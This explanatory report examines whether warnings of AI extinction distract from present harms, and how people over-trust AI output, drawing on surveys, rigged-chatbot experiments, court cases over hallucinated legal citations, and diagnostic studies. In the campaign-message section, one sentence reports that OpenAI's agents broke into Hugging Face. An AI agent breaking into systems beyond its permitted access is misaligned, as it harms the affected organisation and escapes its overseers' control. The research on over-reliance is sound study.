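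Search data give a rough idea of what people look up without being prompted. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, examined worldwide Google searches from August 2021 to September 2025. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked in late May 2023, when hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement comparing the risk to pandemics and nuclear war. But they remained rare, and the international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park that November hardly affected them. Searches for "AI suicide" jumped far higher in August 2025, after news coverage of the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, and searches for "AI regulation" rose at the same time. These figures make it hard to believe that concern about extinction was keeping people from thinking about every other danger, although someone worried about extinction may search for other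 terms.

### Distraction through institutions

A defender of the hypothesis can reply that the main concern was always the editors, foundations and legislators who decide what to cover, fund and regulate, rather than readers. If any of them moved time or money from present harms to extinction, people could suffer even if public opinion stayed the same. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) take Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence against an effect on individuals, but think it leaves open what happens to public agendas, funding and regulation.

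Swoboda and colleagues, most of them philosophers, reconstruct this version of the argument with two premises. The first is that talk of extinction has four effects: it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they push for self-regulation, lets companies steer public debate towards future risks, and leads politicians to write laws about future AI. The second is that if it has these effects, it distracts from the harms AI causes today. For each effect, the researchers ask whether it exists, whether talk of extinction caused it and whether it would distract anyone.

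Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion. But Swoboda and colleagues think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, since it could have produced both the investment and the fear. They accept that executives are prominent in policy discussions, but point out that executives were powerful before anyone listened to them about extinction. In other industries, such as tobacco and energy, executives have typically played down the risks of their products. A company that exaggerated them would be gambling, because frightened politicians might regulate it.

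They cite California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI also covered bias, fraud and job losses. The Bletchley Park summit emphasised existential risk, but they consider this normal for an international meeting, much as a climate summit concentrates on global warming rather than habitat loss.

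They conclude that the argument is largely unsupported. They concede that trade-offs can arise, since someone worried about present harms might fund the cleaning of biased training data, which might do little to prevent a takeover. One of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the letter that Gebru and her colleagues attacked.

Their evidence suggests that present harms still get attention, but it is weaker on whether they get as much as they would without talk of catastrophe. If nobody had been talking about catastrophe, Newsom might have signed more bills on discrimination, or fewer because AI would have seemed less urgent. The philosophers also report that search interest in AI ethics and funding for organisations in that field had held steady or grown. This rules out a collapse, but both might otherwise have grown faster. Their examples come from a few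 years in a few places, mostly the United States, and cover only some of the ways an institution could be distracted.

The critics have not filled this gap either. Hanna and Bender complain that in 2023 companies gave President Biden "toothless" voluntary commitments that hinted at apocalyptic threats. But to show that such talk distracted the government, they would need evidence that it would otherwise have done more about present harms. A researcher could compare grants, committee hearings and news coverage before and after a major extinction warning, ideally using a country or newspaper where the warning got little notice as a control. Researchers could also run an experiment in which they brief randomly chosen legislative staff on extinction and record which bills the staff then work on. Until somebody does such a study, the institutional version remains possible but unproven.

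Some replies to the critics do not depend on measuring distraction. In *Big bang, low bar* (2024), the philosopher Huw Price challenges the *Nature* editorial, arguing that the worse a disaster would be, the less probable it has to be before people can safely ignore it. If he is right, extinction deserves some attention even if other causes suffer for it. In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (2023), Brauner and Chan make the more conciliatory case that people can discuss both kinds of harm. But neither reply settles how a regulator should divide a fixed budget between them.

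### A contest between campaign messages

Campaigners have reason to care about the same question, because they need to know which dangers will move people to act. Trippenbach and colleagues tested this on 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. They wrote three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of fifteen questions, participants saw four of the eighteen messages, chosen at random, and picked the most and least compelling reasons to take action, such as signing a petition or contacting a representative.

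This method, known as maximum difference scaling, prevents people from calling every message important. A message scores well if people often pick it as the best of four and seldom as the worst. The scores are therefore relative, and one message would come last even if all eighteen were inspiring.

Messages about jobs scored highest on average. Messages about children also did very well, and their scores varied least. Messages about existential risk scored lowest. They ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups, and did best among people aged 18 to 24, where they ranked fourth of six. Mental health messages also did poorly, but mainly because of one about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real. Among the other mental health messages, people picked them as best about as often as worst.

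Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and engage less with dangers they can't relate to their own lives. They admit they have no direct experimental evidence that any of this explains reactions to AI. Three messages are too few to represent a theme, and picking a message in a survey is much easier than contacting a politician. People in their focus groups cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the risk to political action, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. The winning theme might therefore produce less action than its score suggests. The test also took place nine months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and that break-in may have made loss of control seem less abstract.

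The researchers work for campaign and policy groups and are worried about extinction. They wanted to learn how to win support for rules that would reduce catastrophic risks, and concluded that campaigners should start with jobs and children. Public anger about a chatbot's part in a teenager's death, for instance, could lead to mandatory safety tests and independent audits, which might also catch more dangerous systems. The researchers acknowledge that politicians might only set age limits for chatbots. If their strategy works, concern about present harms would draw attention towards catastrophe, the reverse of the distraction hypothesis.

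The test suggests that extinction is a poor way to capture the public's attention. But a company that wants to avoid regulation might be happy with a danger that impresses people without moving them to act. Bender described something like this in May 2026, when she told the BBC that AI companies were saying "look over here" while they damaged the environment and exploited workers, according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). The message test can't show whether warnings of extinction discourage action, because every participant compared messages and nobody's willingness to act was measured without any messages.

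### Where over-trust fits

None of the six themes in the message test was over-trust. The closest was the therapist message, which was about someone who relied on an AI system and regretted it. Hoes and Gilardi name bias, misinformation and job losses among the immediate harms in their article, but not people relying on AI without checking it. Their result may not hold for over-trust, because campaigners and news stories keep job losses and bias in view, and a harm with less publicity might be easier to forget.

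Some people who rejected the 2023 pause letter did worry about over-trust. Murray, writing for the University of California, quotes a language-model researcher who declined to sign it. The researcher thought the real danger was "misleadingly intelligent" models, good enough for people to use in critical applications but less reliable than they seem.

Talk of extinction could reduce this danger by making people warier of AI in general, so that they check its answers more. It could also increase the danger by making AI seem so powerful that people defer to it, as Skitka suspected they do with computers, and check its answers less. The increase in perceived capability in Hoes and Gilardi's first study doesn't show which effect occurs, because a system can seem capable of doing harm without seeming reliable. A better test would be to show people the same headlines, give them a chatbot whose answers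 contain planted errors, and count how many errors they catch.

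## Chatbot answers accepted unchecked at work and in court

An earlier survey of workers asked whether they check what chatbots tell them, a question the 2026 polls left out. In 2026, two researchers tested this directly by giving people a chatbot they had rigged to be wrong about half the time. Courts also provide evidence, because a judge may describe publicly how a lawyer came to rely on a case that a chatbot invented. This makes law one of the few fields with detailed records of unchecked AI output.

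### Who the survey percentages describe

Between November 2024 and January 2025, a University of Melbourne team surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, with funding from the consulting firm KPMG. Melbourne Business School's press release, *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* (2025), reports that 46 percent of people were willing to trust AI, 66 percent relied on its output without evaluating it, and 56 percent made mistakes in their work because of it.

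The 46 percent covers everyone in the survey, including people who never use AI, while the other two figures cover only employees who use AI at work. Employees were somewhat more trusting when asked about AI for work, with 53 percent willing to trust it. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) gives the full results.

The 66 percent and the 56 percent also include everyone who answered "rarely":

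| What employees who use AI at work said they had done | Never | Rarely | Sometimes or more often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relied on AI output without evaluating it | 34% | 24% | 42% |
| Made mistakes in their work due to AI | 44% | 25% | 31% |
| Put less effort into their work because they could rely on AI | 28% | 21% | 51% |

The 66 percent includes both people who once pasted a chatbot's wording into an office party invitation and people who paste it into contracts every day.

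Answers to another question were more reassuring, with 56 percent saying they verify the accuracy of AI output most of the time or always before using it, 40 percent saying rarely or sometimes, and 4 percent saying never. The two results are compatible, since a worker who usually checks may still sometimes skip a check. But neither question covered what the output was for, and detecting unsafe delegation would require asking workers whether they check when a mistake matters.

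Gillespie and colleagues suspect their figures are too low, because people may be reluctant to admit carelessness even in an anonymous survey. Yet 58 percent of employees in organisations that use AI said it had improved the quality or accuracy of work and decisions there, and only 10 percent said it had made them worse. If these employees are right, many workers who skip checks may still do better work with AI than without it, just as the students at Skitka's flight simulator did better overall with an automated aid.

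The survey also found that employees who trusted AI more engaged with it less critically, even after the researchers controlled for their knowledge of AI, its effects on their work and their employer's rules. People who distrust AI therefore seem more likely to check its output, which conflicts with the picture of a public that fears AI and obeys it anyway.

The results for AI training were mixed. Fifty-three percent of employees with AI training regularly engaged critically with AI, compared with 40 percent of those without training. But trained employees were also more likely to report complacent or inappropriate use (63 percent versus 46 percent), and their heavier use of AI did not fully explain the difference. Gillespie and colleagues suggest that trained employees may trust AI more, or feel that their expertise entitles them to decide how to use it.

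These answers are about two years old, and no newer wave of the survey seems to have appeared.

### A chatbot rigged to be wrong

Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave, of the Wharton School at the University of Pennsylvania, planted errors and counted how often people missed them, which a survey can't establish. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026) describes their three main experiments, which had 1,372 participants, including a small extra online sample.

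Participants answered seven questions from the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but many people first think it costs ten.

Some participants could consult a chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-4o, as much or as little as they liked on each question. Hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random for each question, with a short explanation. Participants did not know this (Wharton Executive Education, 2026).

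In the first experiment, 359 people answered questions in a university laboratory, 121 of them without a chatbot. The others consulted a chatbot on just over half of the questions. When they did, they gave its answer 92.7 percent of the time if it was right and 79.8 percent of the time if it was wrong.

The second figure excludes the questions on which people ignored the chatbot. When those are included, people followed the chatbot's wrong answer on about 42 percent of the questions where it gave one. Some of them would have made the same mistake without it, because the chatbot's wrong answer was always the tempting one, and people without a chatbot got 54 percent of the questions wrong.

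The overall scores are a better measure of the harm. People without a chatbot answered 45.8 percent of questions correctly. People with one scored 71.0 percent on questions where it was right and 31.5 percent on questions where it was wrong. Wrong answers from the chatbot lowered scores by about 14 points, and right answers raised them by about 25. People whose chatbot was wrong half the time averaged about 51 percent, slightly better than the 46 percent for people without one. If their habits had stayed the same, the chatbot would have had to be wrong on nearly two-thirds of the questions before it lowered their overall score.

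Shaw and Nave call this behaviour "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI system's answer with little or no scrutiny. They accept that deferring to a better system can be sensible. Their participants could not have known beforehand that this chatbot was so unreliable, and one that nobody had tampered with would probably have deserved more trust on such puzzles. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people miss errors they could have caught with a minute's thought, but weaker evidence that they were unreasonable to trust the chatbot.

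The chatbot raised people's confidence more than the gain in accuracy justified. People with the chatbot rated their confidence in their answers at 77 out of 100, compared with 65 for people without it, but their accuracy was only about 5 points higher. Those who happened to get more wrong answers from the chatbot were not measurably less confident, which fits the earlier suggestion that users seldom notice the mistakes that would make them trust it less.

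The second experiment gave some of its 485 participants only 30 seconds for each question. When participants answered without the chatbot, the time limit cut accuracy from 47 to 33 percent. But among those who consulted the chatbot, participants with the time limit followed its wrong answers about as often as those without it (72 percent versus 75 percent). If people accepted wrong answers mainly for lack of time, the limit should have made them accept more. Time pressure may matter more in work where checking an answer means finding and reading a document instead of thinking through a puzzle.

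In the third experiment, with 450 people, one group earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer. They also learned after every question whether they had got it right, so they could see that the chatbot made mistakes. They still accepted most of its wrong answers, rejecting 42 percent, compared with 20 percent in the other group.

It is unclear whether the money or the feedback helped, because the same people got both. Feedback could have corrected an inflated opinion of the chatbot, while money could have made thinking worth the effort. An experiment that offered only one of them would better show whether people delegate unsafely because they misjudge the risk or because checking seems more trouble than it is worth.

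Money and feedback also raised accuracy on a question people answered without the chatbot, from 42 to 64 percent. On questions where the chatbot was wrong, accuracy rose from 31 to 46 percent. The wrong answers lowered accuracy by about 19 points in the rewarded group and about 12 in the other group. Each person answered only one question without the chatbot, so the difference between those two drops could be due to chance. But the rewards seem to have made people think harder in general rather than protecting them from the chatbot in particular.

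In the first two experiments, people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow the chatbot. In the first experiment, this was also true when the chatbot was wrong. But participants rated their trust after doing the puzzles, so their experience with the chatbot may have affected their ratings.

### A murder appeal written with ChatGPT

Participants in these experiments lost at most some pocket money by following a wrong answer. In *State v. Sandoval*, a criminal appeal in New Mexico, the defendant had the most to lose, but someone else was using the chatbot. Oscar Renee Sandoval had received a life sentence in 2025 for murdering the mother of his children, and Stephen Aarons, a Santa Fe lawyer, agreed to take his appeal.

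Aarons gave ChatGPT a computer-generated trial transcript along with other case materials. He later told the New Mexico Supreme Court that he had presumed ChatGPT would generate "a bulletproof summary", according to the Reuters story *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* in The Jerusalem Post.

Bot Mutiny's *NM Supreme Court Holds Lawyer in Contempt Over ChatGPT Brief* (2026) lists the problems that the court found in the brief Aarons filed. Four of the witnesses did not exist, including two supposed police officers. The brief also attributed false testimony to three other people, on subjects such as threats from Sandoval and the gunman's clothes, and misrepresented two of the court's own earlier decisions. Aarons admitted that he had checked neither the facts nor the law before he signed it.

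In August 2026 the court ordered Aarons to explain the invented material. At a hearing on 21 August, Justice C. Shannon Bacon asked him, "Counsel, do you watch the news?" She said that lawyers who relied on AI hallucinations were a front-page story every day. On 9 September the court held him in contempt, fined him $5,000 and said it would refer him to the state's disciplinary board. It found that he had shown a lack of concern for his client, whom he had not told about the false statements. A public defender had taken over the appeal a week earlier.

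Aarons told Reuters that he was remorseful, that he had made an honest mistake, and that he had not understood how much AI could hallucinate. If so, he misjudged the risk, although a lawyer facing discipline has good reason to plead ignorance instead of haste. He had the transcript, and searching it for each witness's name would probably have exposed the four invented witnesses within minutes. His client, Sandoval, was serving life in prison, so even a small chance of finding a serious error would have justified the search. But Aarons bore only part of the possible loss, since Sandoval was the one serving the sentence.

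In other cases, the user may barely have decided to delegate anything. In November 2026 the Guardian reported that a senior crown prosecutor had cited an imaginary precedent to the High Court in London. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes the newspaper's understanding that the precedent came from an AI response generated during an internet search. Two judges called the prosecutor's explanation "unsatisfactory". Someone who reads the first result of a web search may not think of this as asking an AI system to do legal research.

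Checking would not have fixed every case. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) reports that an English police officer uploaded a transcript of interviews with a mother to Microsoft's Copilot and asked it for a victim personal statement that would bring the highest sentence and make a judge weep. Judges in the Court of Appeal said that no officer should ever prepare a witness statement in this way. A witness statement should contain the witness's own account, so the officer would have been wrong to delegate it even if Copilot's draft had contained no fabrications.

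### What Charlotin's database contains

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, maintains a public database of court decisions about AI hallucinations. It started with 87 cases in May 2025, according to the newsletter dustincoledata, and contained 2,184 on 10 October 2026, according to Vaquill, a company that sells legal data.

The United States accounts for 1,492 of the cases. People representing themselves were responsible for 885 (59 percent) and lawyers for 587 (39 percent). About twenty involve neither group, and some of these concern expert witnesses, prosecutors or judges. The United States also had the most cases in June, when AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) put Canada second with 173 and Australia third with 74. Charlotin relies partly on people sending him cases, so the ranking may reflect who reports them as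 well as where they happen.

People without a lawyer have a better excuse than lawyers for not checking a chatbot's answers. They may not know where to look up a case or how to tell whether it supports their argument, so checking is harder for them and catches fewer errors. Their alternative to the chatbot may also be no legal help at all. Relying on it could be a reasonable risk for some of them, though an invented precedent can still lose them a good claim and waste the other side's money.

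The database grew quickly throughout 2026, but its growth didn't clearly speed up. freeCodeCamp reports around 700 cases in January and 1,633 in late June, or between five and six new cases a day. From then until 10 October, it grew by about five a day. The problem may have stopped accelerating. But according to freeCodeCamp, the maintainers say they can't keep up. If that's right, the steady pace may reflect how many decisions they can process.

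Invented citations are the most common type of error, according to Social Science Space's *A status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026), which analysed cases up to December 2025. Misrepresented precedents and false quotations are also frequent. These are harder to catch, because a lawyer who looks up the real case still has to read it to discover the error.

Lawyers can't avoid the problem by buying a specialist product. Most of the American entries about lawyers don't identify the tool, but Vaquill found 117 that do. About half of these list ChatGPT or another GPT model, and roughly 30 to 40 list a product sold to lawyers.

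Other counts use different criteria. The barrister Matthew Lee tracks confirmed and suspected cases in the United Kingdom. His total reached 100 on 28 October 2026 (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*), up from 76 eight weeks earlier (*76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations*). The Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments from England and Wales and found at least 25 cases in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools. Lee's total is larger partly because it covers more of the country and more than one year.

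### The filings that nobody counts

These totals can't show how careful lawyers are, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepare with AI and get right. The number of cases that reach a database such as Charlotin's depends on four things:

*recorded cases* = *N* × *a* × *f* × *s*

Here *N* is the number of court filings and *a* is the share prepared with AI. Of those, *f* is the share that still contain a false authority when they reach the court, and *s* is the chance that the court notices it and writes about it, and that the case ends up in the database. We need *f* to judge whether people check enough, but the database supplies only the left-hand side. Charlotin acknowledges on the site that he does not track every fake citation or every use of AI in court filings.

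The 1,492 recorded cases of false authorities in American filings, spread over more than three years, are a tiny fraction of the millions of filings American courts receive each year. If courts notice most false authorities, almost everyone who uses AI for a filing either gets a correct answer or checks it. But if courts notice only one in a hundred, about 150,000 filings have contained false authorities, and most of them may have misled someone.

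A 2025 study by Varun Magesh and colleagues, cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), found that legal research products hallucinate at rates of 17 to 33 percent, even though they look up real documents before answering. If lawyers routinely pasted such answers into their filings unchecked, a large share of AI-assisted filings would contain errors. Either lawyers remove most of these errors or courts miss most of them, and the database doesn't show which. Newer products may also make fewer mistakes than those in the study.

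A researcher could get much closer to *f* by checking every citation in a random sample of filings. Some of this would be easy to automate. Charlotin offers a reference checker called Pelaikan, according to *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). This gives him, like Vaquill, a commercial interest in the problem. Finding out which filings involved AI would be harder, since lawyers may not want to admit it. An anonymous survey of the lawyers in the sample could give a rough estimate of how many did.

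### Whether publicity and penalties change behaviour

In June 2023 a federal court in New York imposed a $5,000 penalty in *Mata v. Avianca*, the first widely publicised case in which lawyers cited decisions that ChatGPT had made up. The programmer Simon Willison suspected at the time that the story would spread and "inoculate" lawyers against the same mistake. In *AI Hallucination Cases* (Willison, 2025), he called this assumption naive.

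The figures support him. Vaquill found 4 American entries involving lawyers from 2023, 14 from 2024, 207 from 2025 and 361 from 2026 up to early October. Lawyers kept filing invented cases despite the publicity.

Publicity may still have helped. In the terms used above, it should reduce *f*, but the recorded total also rises when more lawyers use AI and when judges get better at spotting false citations. If four times as many filings involved AI in 2025 as in 2024, and courts were four times as likely to notice and record an error, the total would have risen sixteenfold with no change in carefulness. It actually rose a little less than fifteenfold. Nobody has measured either factor, so these multiples are only an illustration, but they are plausible. Charlotin also launched the database in 2025, so he may have missed more of the earlier cases.

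Individual cases are better evidence that knowing about the risk is not enough. Brinsa, in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, describes a lawyer who led the AI subcommittee at his firm, which had rules on AI use and had trained over 200 of its staff. When he found out that his filing contained invented quotations from real cases, he sent the court a corrected version that removed the quotation marks but still described the cases wrongly. The court ordered him to pay $2,500. He must have known that AI makes things up, and by the time of the correction he knew exactly where to look, but checking the descriptions would have meant reading the decisions, which was more work than removing quotation marks.

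The usual penalty gives a lawyer little financial reason to check a filing for invented cases. Vaquill found a dollar figure in 158 of the 587 entries involving American lawyers, and the median was $3,000. Suppose a filing has a one-in-ten chance of containing an invented case, and the court would notice half the time. If 27 percent of the lawyers who are caught have to pay $3,000, skipping the check costs about $40 on average, much less than an hour of most lawyers' time.

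The median penalty is only part of the deterrent. A few penalties are far higher, and the largest in Vaquill's count was $110,204. Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026) reports that an Ontario lawyer had to pay $31,150 in costs, which an expert called the highest figure from any Canadian court or tribunal. In a New York case, a judge imposed sanctions that ended the case and then ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the opposing lawyers who had uncovered his use of AI, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. Courts can also suspend lawyers, and clients may avoid a lawyer whose name appears in a story about fake cases. Lawyers have plenty of reason to check a chatbot's answers, but only if they consider these consequences as well as the typical fine.

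Courts also punish lawyers for how they respond after someone finds the error. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, a federal appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 and wrote that the penalty would probably have been lower if she had taken responsibility and been more forthcoming. Another appeals court made a similar remark in *Lnu v. Blanche*, where it fined lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. This gives lawyers a reason to admit errors quickly, which limits the harm, but less reason to check beforehand.

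The third chatbot experiment suggests another reason fines may do little. Shaw and Nave told the rewarded participants after every question whether they were right, but a lawyer who files an unchecked brief usually hears nothing, because the brief had no errors or nobody noticed them. Either way, the lawyer has saved an afternoon. After a few such filings, checking may seem pointless, just as Summer Yue grew overconfident after a few good weeks with her email agent. If a later brief does draw a penalty, it comes too late to help the client in that case.

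In the Melbourne survey, 67 percent of AI users whose employer had banned generative AI said they had used AI against policy, for example by uploading company information, compared with 33 percent of those whose employer had no policy. Gillespie and colleagues suggest that outright bans may be ineffective. But the figures cover only people who use AI at work, and anyone who uses generative AI despite a ban is already breaking the rules. Bans may have kept other employees from using AI, and the figures would not include them.

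Differences between courts would allow a better test. One federal appeals court considered but rejected a rule requiring lawyers to certify how they had used AI, while another imposed a two-year certification requirement on a single firm it had sanctioned. If some courts adopt such a rule for everyone, researchers could compare random samples of filings from before and after, using filings from courts without the rule as a control. An easier test could start with Charlotin's data, which are free to download. Lawyers face professional discipline, but people who represent themselves do not. If discipline works, the lawyers' share of new cases should shrink over time, unless lawyers are also taking up AI faster.

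### Deloitte's report to the Australian government

Most work has no opposing side with a reason to look for mistakes, as a court case does, so errors can spread further before anyone finds them. In 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte delivered a report to an Australian government department for A$439,000. dustincoledata recounts that the report quoted a Federal Court judge, misspelling her name and attributing words to her that were not hers. It also cited nonexistent academic papers and a second judge who did not exist. Deloitte later refunded part of the fee.

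The newsletter lists two similar cases from 2026. In May, EY withdrew a report in which 16 of the 27 citations were broken, misattributed or made up. KPMG withdrew a report in June after an outside analysis could confirm only 5 of its 45 citations. KPMG had helped fund the survey in which two-thirds of employees who use AI admitted relying on its output without evaluating it. Judges and papers that never existed are hard to explain as ordinary mistakes, but links can break and people can misattribute quotations without a chatbot's involvement.

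A large firm can have several people read a report before it goes out, but that makes the firm safer than a lawyer working alone only if someone looks up the sources. In Skitka's second flight-simulator experiment, adding a second crew member made no difference to the errors. At a consulting firm, a report's author and reviewer may each assume that the other checks the references, and the client, who is paying for expertise it lacks, may assume that both do.

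Employees who hide their use of AI make its mistakes harder to catch. Fifty-seven percent of AI users in the Melbourne survey said they had presented AI-generated content as their own or avoided revealing that they had used AI. A manager who thinks a careful colleague wrote a passage has less reason to look up its sources than one who knows it came from a chatbot.

People joke about this kind of delegation too, and those jokes are closer to the problem than the ones about Skynet. In November 2025, Willison quoted a TikTok video by Ada James about Brenda, an office worker who builds the formulas for a financial report. Her boss needs to change something and asks AI instead of Brenda. The AI gets it wrong, and he can't tell because he doesn't understand Excel. James points out that Brenda, unlike the AI, is "not hallucinating."

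## Doctors who follow wrong AI advice

When a doctor accepts a wrong answer from an AI system, most of the harm falls on the patient, just as Sandoval had more to lose than his lawyer. Over-trust is easier to measure in medicine than in law. Researchers can give doctors cases with known diagnoses, add AI advice that is sometimes wrong, and count how often the doctors follow it. They can also run trials with real patients to compare how well doctors do with and without the AI. AI advice looks dangerous in the experiments with known diagnoses but helpful in the largest trial with real patients.

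### Mammograms with wrong suggestions

In the best-known experiment, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system but actually simulated by the researchers. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

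| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but when the AI's suggestion was wrong, even the very experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more than half the time. Inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow a suggestion that overstated the danger.

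The table compares right advice with wrong advice, so it doesn't show how the radiologists would have done without advice. The simulated system was also wrong in 30 percent of the test cases, far more often than systems in clinical use, and no patient's treatment depended on the ratings. For these reasons, *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a critical review of AI in diagnosis, treats the experiment as proof that radiologists are susceptible to bad advice, but not as an estimate of how much harm such advice does in practice.

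In another experiment that Sánchez describes, the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether it was labelled as coming from an AI system or a human expert. These physicians seem to have had trouble with bad advice from either source, whereas Skitka suspected that people defer especially to computers.

Doctors can also make omission errors, missing a problem because the AI didn't flag it. In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten experienced readers from the British breast screening programme interpreted 60 mammograms, then read them again six weeks later with a commercial AI system that marked suspicious areas. On the 14 cancers that the AI failed to mark, the readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they caught, fell from 71 to 39 percent. Eye-tracking cameras also recorded slightly fewer fixations on these images, 0.44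 per second with the AI compared with 0.47 without it.

Surprisingly, on 14 mammograms where the AI had marked something harmless, the readers did better with the AI, correctly clearing 39 percent compared with 21 percent without it. They may have found the harmless marks easy to dismiss once they looked at them. But they may also have become less likely to call anything suspicious in the second round, which would explain both the missed cancers and the better handling of false alarms. Everyone read without the AI first, so the study can't separate the effect of the AI from that of a second reading.

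In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, or bulging arteries, on 20 brain scans, and false alarms from the AI misled some of them. When the AI reported an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated 23 percent of scans as unremarkable, down from 63 percent. Very experienced readers rated 63 percent as unremarkable either way.

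### Planted errors in a chatbot's diagnoses

A radiologist can check a mark on an image by looking again, but a chatbot's diagnosis may take more work to check because the doctor has to think through the case. Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial of this kind of advice in Pakistan from June to August 2025 and published it in a journal in 2026. According to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o) and ordinary medical sources as they saw fit. Half the physicians got the recommendations unchanged, and the other half got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

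Physicians who got the flawed advice scored 73.3 percent on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 percent for the others. Their first-choice diagnosis was right 76.1 percent of the time, compared with 90.5 percent. These averages understate the effect of a planted error because half the cases in the flawed group had none. If those physicians did as well as the others on the three unaltered cases, they must have got about 62 percent of first-choice diagnoses right on the three altered ones.

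Using the chatbot was optional, and about 70 percent of participants in each group consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. All of them had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. The course evidently did not stop all of them from following wrong advice. It may still have helped, but the trial had no untrained physicians for comparison. Training did reduce commission errors in Skitka's flight simulator, so it would be worth running a trial that randomly assigns the course.

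The trial also had no group working without ChatGPT, so it shows that wrong advice is worse than right advice but not whether it is worse than no advice. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) measured unaided performance in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, though without a randomised control group. They gave 46 physicians who treat skin conditions an AI system called CORA, which cites passages from guidelines and textbooks. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions. For each question, they answered alone, then saw CORA's answer and sources, judged whether each source supported that answer, and decided whether to change their own. The researchers did not plant errors, but CORA made some.

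The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones, 17 of them when CORA was wrong. Having a second chance to answer probably explains little of the gain, since nobody corrected an initially wrong answer in the 44 cases where CORA was also wrong.

Physicians were more likely to adopt CORA's answer when a source seemed to support it, whether or not the answer was right. When CORA was right and a physician had been wrong, the physician switched 77 percent of the time if at least one source seemed to support CORA, and 34 percent of the time if none did. When CORA was wrong and the physician had been right, physicians kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases if no source seemed to support CORA, but in only 8 of 23 if one did. These numbers are small, and physicians who were already unsure may have been quicker to see support. But the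 physicians who gave up a right answer had read the evidence and misjudged it, often because a passage was about the right disease or drug but did not establish the answer.

### When following the AI pays off

A simple formula shows when this sort of reliance helps. Let *a* be the chance that the AI is right, *c* the chance that the clinician gives the right answer when the AI is right, and *r* the chance that the clinician gives the right answer when the AI is wrong. The clinician's overall accuracy is then

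*a* × *c* + (1 − *a*) × *r*

Suppose a clinician is right 80 percent of the time without help, 95 percent of the time when an AI gives correct advice, and 30 percent of the time when it gives wrong advice. The first two rows of the table use these invented values with a good AI and a poor one. The third row uses values calculated from the counts that Chanda and colleagues published.

| Setting | *a* | *c* | *r* | Accuracy with AI | Accuracy without AI |
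|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented, good AI | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.885 | 0.80 |
| Invented, poor AI | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Physicians with CORA | 0.875 | 0.896 | 0.337 | 0.826 | 0.708 |

The invented clinician behaves the same way in both rows, including when the AI is wrong. The habit of following AI advice raises accuracy by 8.5 points with the good AI and lowers it by 11 with the poor one. It has no net effect when the AI is right about 77 percent of the time. An experiment with many planted errors can therefore make the habit look disastrous even if it helps patients in a hospital with a better system.

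Users' dependence on a system is also harder to see when the system is reliable. The suggestions in the mammography experiment were wrong 30 percent of the time, and the figures imply that at that rate very experienced radiologists would be almost 10 percentage points more accurate overall than inexperienced ones. If the suggestions were wrong only 5 percent of the time and the radiologists behaved the same way, the gap would shrink to about 4 points. A hospital that looked only at overall accuracy might not notice that its junior staff could hardly ever catch the system's mistakes.

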